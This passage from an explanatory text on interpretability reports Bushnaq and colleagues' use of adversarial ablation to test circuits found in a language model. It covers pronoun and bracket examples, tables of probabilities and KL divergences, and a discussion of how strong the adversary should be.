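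The model predicts "her" after "The princess lost" with probability 0.586, and "his" after "The prince lost" with probability 0.512. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the components behind each prediction, first with ordinary ablation and then against the adversary. The table shows the probability of the right pronoun.

| Graph | Components | Run alone | Random ablation outside | Adversarial ablation outside |
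|---|---|---|---|---|
| Princess, ordinary search | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| Princess, adversarial search | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| Prince, adversarial search | 160 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.383 |

Ablating some combinations of supposedly irrelevant components makes "her" almost impossible, even though the six-component graph is easy to read and works on a new prompt. One path in the graph carries the information that "princess" is female forward to "lost" through attention in the last layer. The other detects the verb and makes a pronoun more likely. On "The lady lost her crown", the same six components at the same positions again give "her" a probability of 0.895. The only possible warning sign in the first two columns of probabilities is that the graph gives "her" a much higher probability than the model does.

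Random ablation doesn't find those combinations, and using it to search for a circuit doesn't help much either. A search that used only random ablation kept 14 components, and the resulting graph also fell below 0.0005 against the adversary.

Bushnaq and colleagues don't dismiss the six components as spurious, because the six match the strongest paths in the 150-component graph almost exactly, and removing one of them from the intact model changes its top prediction to "his". They think the six are enough to promote "her" but don't suppress other parts of the model that would predict something else. That suppression isn't needed when everything outside the six is switched off.

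The second example is the prompt "< u , v", after which the model predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547. An ordinary search found 14 components that give the right answer when run alone but fail completely under adversarial ablation. The adversarial search kept 158. Bushnaq and colleagues also ran a check that doesn't depend on the adversary's choices. In the intact model, ablating the layer 1 attention outputs that appear in the larger graph cut the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.015, so the model needs them. Removing the same components from the 158-component graph left the probability at about 1.000 under ordinary ablation but cut it to 0.021 under adversarial ablation. Only adversarial ablation correctly showed that these components matter, which is better evidence for the method than the collapse of the small graphs.

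### What the larger graphs still miss

The 150-component graph doesn't fully account for the prediction either. Its probability of 0.443 under attack is below the model's 0.586, and Bushnaq and colleagues say it still doesn't capture all the relevant computation.

The circuit also gives "her" a probability of 1.000 when run alone, so it must omit whatever keeps the model's confidence down. The choice of loss probably explains this. For these graphs, the search used cross-entropy on the right answer, so an adversary trying to lower the probability of "her" will leave every component that opposes "her" running. Including such a component in the graph therefore adds a node without improving the loss. In the five-component example, the search would keep +3, +2 and +1.5. The adversary could do no worse than leave both negative components on, which gives 2, the same as the full model. The search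 would therefore leave out the −4 component, although it has the largest effect. With KL divergence as the loss, the adversary could increase the loss by ablating −4 and making the circuit overconfident, so there would be a reason to include that component.

A graph of 150 nodes is also much harder to understand than one of six. Bushnaq and colleagues did not try to explain all of it, and traced only its two strongest paths, which were already in the small graph. The adversary shows how much this explanation leaves out, but not what the missing parts do.

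### How strong the adversary should be

An unrestricted adversary can make a sound circuit claim look false. Suppose 1,000 components outside the circuit each add or subtract 0.01 from the logit difference, with signs that vary at random from prompt to prompt. Together they make almost no difference, and ablating a random half of them typically shifts the total by less than 0.2. But an adversary that sees the prompt can ablate only the 500 or so that raise the logit difference on that prompt, which lowers it by about 5. Most people would still say that the model isn't using those components.

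When Bushnaq and colleagues decompose a whole model, they make the adversary use one ablation scheme for an entire batch of prompts, which makes it hard to exploit noise that changes sign between prompts. With 128 prompts in the example above, the best shared scheme would lower the logit difference by only about 0.35 on average. The adversary can still exploit a component whose effect is systematic across prompts.

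This safeguard does little for the princess graphs, because each explains a single prompt. Instead, a limit of four gradient steps restrains the adversary. Some of the collapse to 0.0005 could therefore come from the adversary exploiting noise, and the 150-component graph could be large partly because the search kept some components only to stop the adversary from using them. The bracket experiment suggests that noise is not the whole explanation, since the layer 1 components mattered in the intact model too.

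Results also depend on how long the adversary runs. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the original model and their decomposition of it, with one shared scheme per batch:

| Gradient steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A claim that a circuit survives adversarial ablation means little unless it gives the number of steps used to find the ablation. Bushnaq and colleagues would like more robustness, but not complete robustness, and they admit they have no satisfying rule for where to stop. As a practical standard, they suggest that a decomposition should survive the ablations people would realistically want to perform on the inputs they care about. They consider a component that matters only under one very particular combination of ablations to be slightly involved in the computation, and think it is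 usually better to leave it out and keep the description shorter. That is reasonable for editing a model but less so for ruling out rare bad behaviour, because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes, components outside a circuit may be the ones that handle edge cases.

Bushnaq and colleagues believe that the fault in their small graphs affects any method that selects parts of a network by masking without an adversary. They say such methods account for "a large fraction" of the literature on finding subgraphs. They base this on how the methods work and did not run their adversary on the published circuits. Their own search also had unusual freedom, with thousands of tiny components at each position and only one prompt to satisfy. Wang and colleagues' 26 heads had to work on sentences from 15 templates, which makes it harder for a combination to succeed by luck.

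Still, results from other settings support the same conclusion. Many of Hadad and colleagues' image circuits failed once the replacement values could vary, and Gao and colleagues had a similar problem in their early experiments. The adversary switches components on and off, whereas their tests used values from other inputs, so a circuit could pass one kind of test and fail the other.
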